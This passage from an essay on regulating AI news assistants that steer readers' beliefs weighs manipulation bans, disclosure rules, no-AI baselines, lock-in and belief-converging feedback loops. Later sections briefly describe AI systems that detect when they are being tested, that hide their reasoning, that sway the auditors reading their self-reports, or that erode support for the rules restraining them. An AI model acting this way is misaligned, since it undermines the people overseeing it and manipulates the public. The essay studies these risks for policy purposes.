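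Their list includes flattery, threats, stirring up fear and cherry-picking, which is the most relevant to the news assistant. Unlike a ban on falsehoods, a ban on cherry-picking would cover a selection of true stories. But an assistant that must drop ninety stories a day is always selecting, so an inspector needs an idea of a fair selection before she can call one cherry-picked. This standard therefore still needs a baseline, though for stories instead of beliefs.

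El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames a client about his body. The expected link between techniques and outcomes was weak in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which El-Sayed helped run. A ban on manipulative cues might have made those conversations more respectful without much changing how far people's beliefs moved from the baseline.

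Another approach is to make operators disclose how they select information. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) proposes that governments require audited reports from dominant search companies on how often AI answers appear, which kinds of sites they cite and how many of their claims lack support. A similar report on the news assistant would state that crime made up 8% of the available stories and 40% of those the assistant showed. An inspector could check these figures in an afternoon. Disclosure would expose the slant to journalists and competitors, though it might do little to protect readers, as with the warnings about biased writing assistants.

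Aral and colleagues also suggest a "link-out floor", which would require AI answers on subjects such as public health to display a minimum number of links to varied sources. Few people may use the links. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew study in which Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. If 8% of the assistant's readers followed a link to the police figures and lost all their excess worry, the average shift would fall only from eight points to about 7.4. The links matter more if they keep rival sources in business, because an inspector or a suspicious reader then has other sources to consult.

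Rules of this kind also produce errors, because a publisher can break them by omitting a link that nobody would have clicked, or follow them all and still change people's beliefs by a permitted method.

### How long a rule could last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years or longer. If so, AI inspectors could keep enforcing a rule against steering long after everyone who wrote it had died.

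The rule would first have to survive a period in which the people enforcing it also get their information from AI. Epstein and Li's experiment showed that biased search results could change opinions about artificial intelligence itself. This suggests that systems far more persuasive than people could weaken public support for the rules that restrain them, perhaps without anyone intending it. Limiting how far AI may shift each belief would be only a partial defence, because a very capable system could move a thousand beliefs by four points each, choosing the ones that together do most to change a vote.

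### When everyone uses AI

An effect-based standard that uses the no-AI baseline needs people who are not exposed to AI, and they are becoming harder to find. Aral and colleagues ran the same Google searches in 2024 and 2025. AI answers appeared in 7 countries in the first year and 229 in the second, and the share of US searches with AI answers rose from 42% to 67%. For searches about Covid, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%, which left far fewer searches without AI answers for comparison. France was among the few countries still without these answers, but people there can use other AI systems and talk to people abroad.

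People who remain unexposed may also be unusual. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by forbidding its use on randomly chosen tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its results were unreliable. A six-month trial of the news assistant could easily have the same problem if only people who distrust AI were willing to go without it.

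People in the comparison group may also encounter AI, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls contamination. For example, an employee might share AI-written templates with colleagues who are supposed to work without AI. For news, a trial would fall short even if everyone complied. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) compares a trial in which one person gives up social media to a trial in which one tenant stops smoking in a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. The tenant still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the trial understates the effect of everyone stopping.

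Suppose worry about crime would average 50 if nobody used the assistant but averages 58 when everyone does. If one person stops using it, her worry falls only to 56, because her neighbours still talk about crime and newspapers now imitate the assistant. A trial comparing people who use the assistant with people who stopped would measure a shift of two points, well within the limit, although the assistant has raised the population's average by eight.

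Felton suggests that assigning whole groups could help researchers study widespread access to generative AI, but that they still couldn't measure changes in institutions unless a large part of a country gave up the technology. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains more generally that when people affect one another, a single experiment shows the results of only one pattern of treatment, and researchers usually need further assumptions to learn about any other pattern. If the whole country is in effect one group, researchers have no other group to compare it with.

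A regulator could instead estimate the baseline from past data. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes interrupted time series, a method that projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. If worry had been falling by two points a year, stood at 52 when the assistant launched and was still 52 a year later, a simple before-and-after comparison would show no effect. The trend implies a fall to 50, so the estimated shift is two points. But the same trend would put worry at 32 after ten years, and by then nobody could tell whether the projection was still reasonable.

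A regulator could still randomly assign people to the assistant or a neutral AI, but that comparison can't reveal a shift that both systems cause.

### Beliefs frozen by a baseline

A regulator worried about losing the comparison group might survey everyone now and keep the answers as a permanent baseline. Suppose readers rate their worry about burglary at 50 this year, and the rule therefore forbids any assistant from ever leaving them above 55. If burglary tripled over the next decade and well-informed readers would rate their worry at 75, the publisher could comply only by hiding the burglaries from readers.

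The problem is worse for moral beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions slavery as an example of a harmful idea on which a population can converge. If a society that accepted slavery had fixed its beliefs as the baseline, an assistant that helped persuade people slavery was wrong would have broken the rule.

Updating the baseline every year avoids this but lets slow shifts add up unnoticed. The regulator could try to update only for changes that AI didn't cause, but it couldn't identify those changes without a group unexposed to AI. Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their 2024 paper. Each of the eight goals they considered for AI systems could either permit unwanted influence or make the system impractically cautious.

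Beliefs might also freeze without any rule. Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI system learns what people think, repeats it to them and then learns from their strengthened opinions. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. In a mathematical model with one AI system and *N* − 1 people, the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

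*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

Here *λ₁* is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *λ₂* is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to get stuck. The weight given to any one person usually falls as the group grows, so a country of millions isn't bound to get stuck. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

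Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases variety rose over time. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers were less varied than traditional search results in every category of query, and linked less often to little-visited websites. Neither study measured whether people's beliefs became more alike. If beliefs did become more alike, a regulator's neutral baseline AI might have learned from opinions that earlier assistants had shaped. It could then reproduce readers' excess worry about crime, and the news assistant would appear to have no effect.

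### Whether aims will become easier to find

An intent-based standard looks more durable because it needs no unexposed group and doesn't hold beliefs at their present level. Its future depends on whether auditing improves faster than systems become harder to read. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at recognising when they are being tested, but researchers are getting better at turning a model's internal activity into text.

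Human aims may become less informative in any case. Hilbert argues that when one model provides the training signal for another, the chain of human intent gets longer but doesn't break. It would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that no longer derived from any human choice, and he says no existing system can do this. But a longer chain is harder to follow. If the publisher asks one AI system to design a better news assistant, and that system chooses what to reward, the publisher's emails may not mention readers.

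Inspectors will probably also rely on AI to audit AI, which creates a problem ordinary audits don't have. An inspector who reads a highly persuasive system's account of its own aims could be swayed by it, and an AI auditor from the same developer might have the same bias. Tests that compare choices under different conditions are less vulnerable to this, because the inspector can count crime stories without reading the system's explanation.

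A rule meant to last for decades would therefore have to specify what happens when an audit can't determine the aim. If the rule requires proof of both aim and effect, the publisher avoids liability in such cases, and the rule weakens as concealment improves. If a measured effect creates a presumption of breach, the publisher must either pay or make its assistant easier to audit, but only while someone can still measure the effect.
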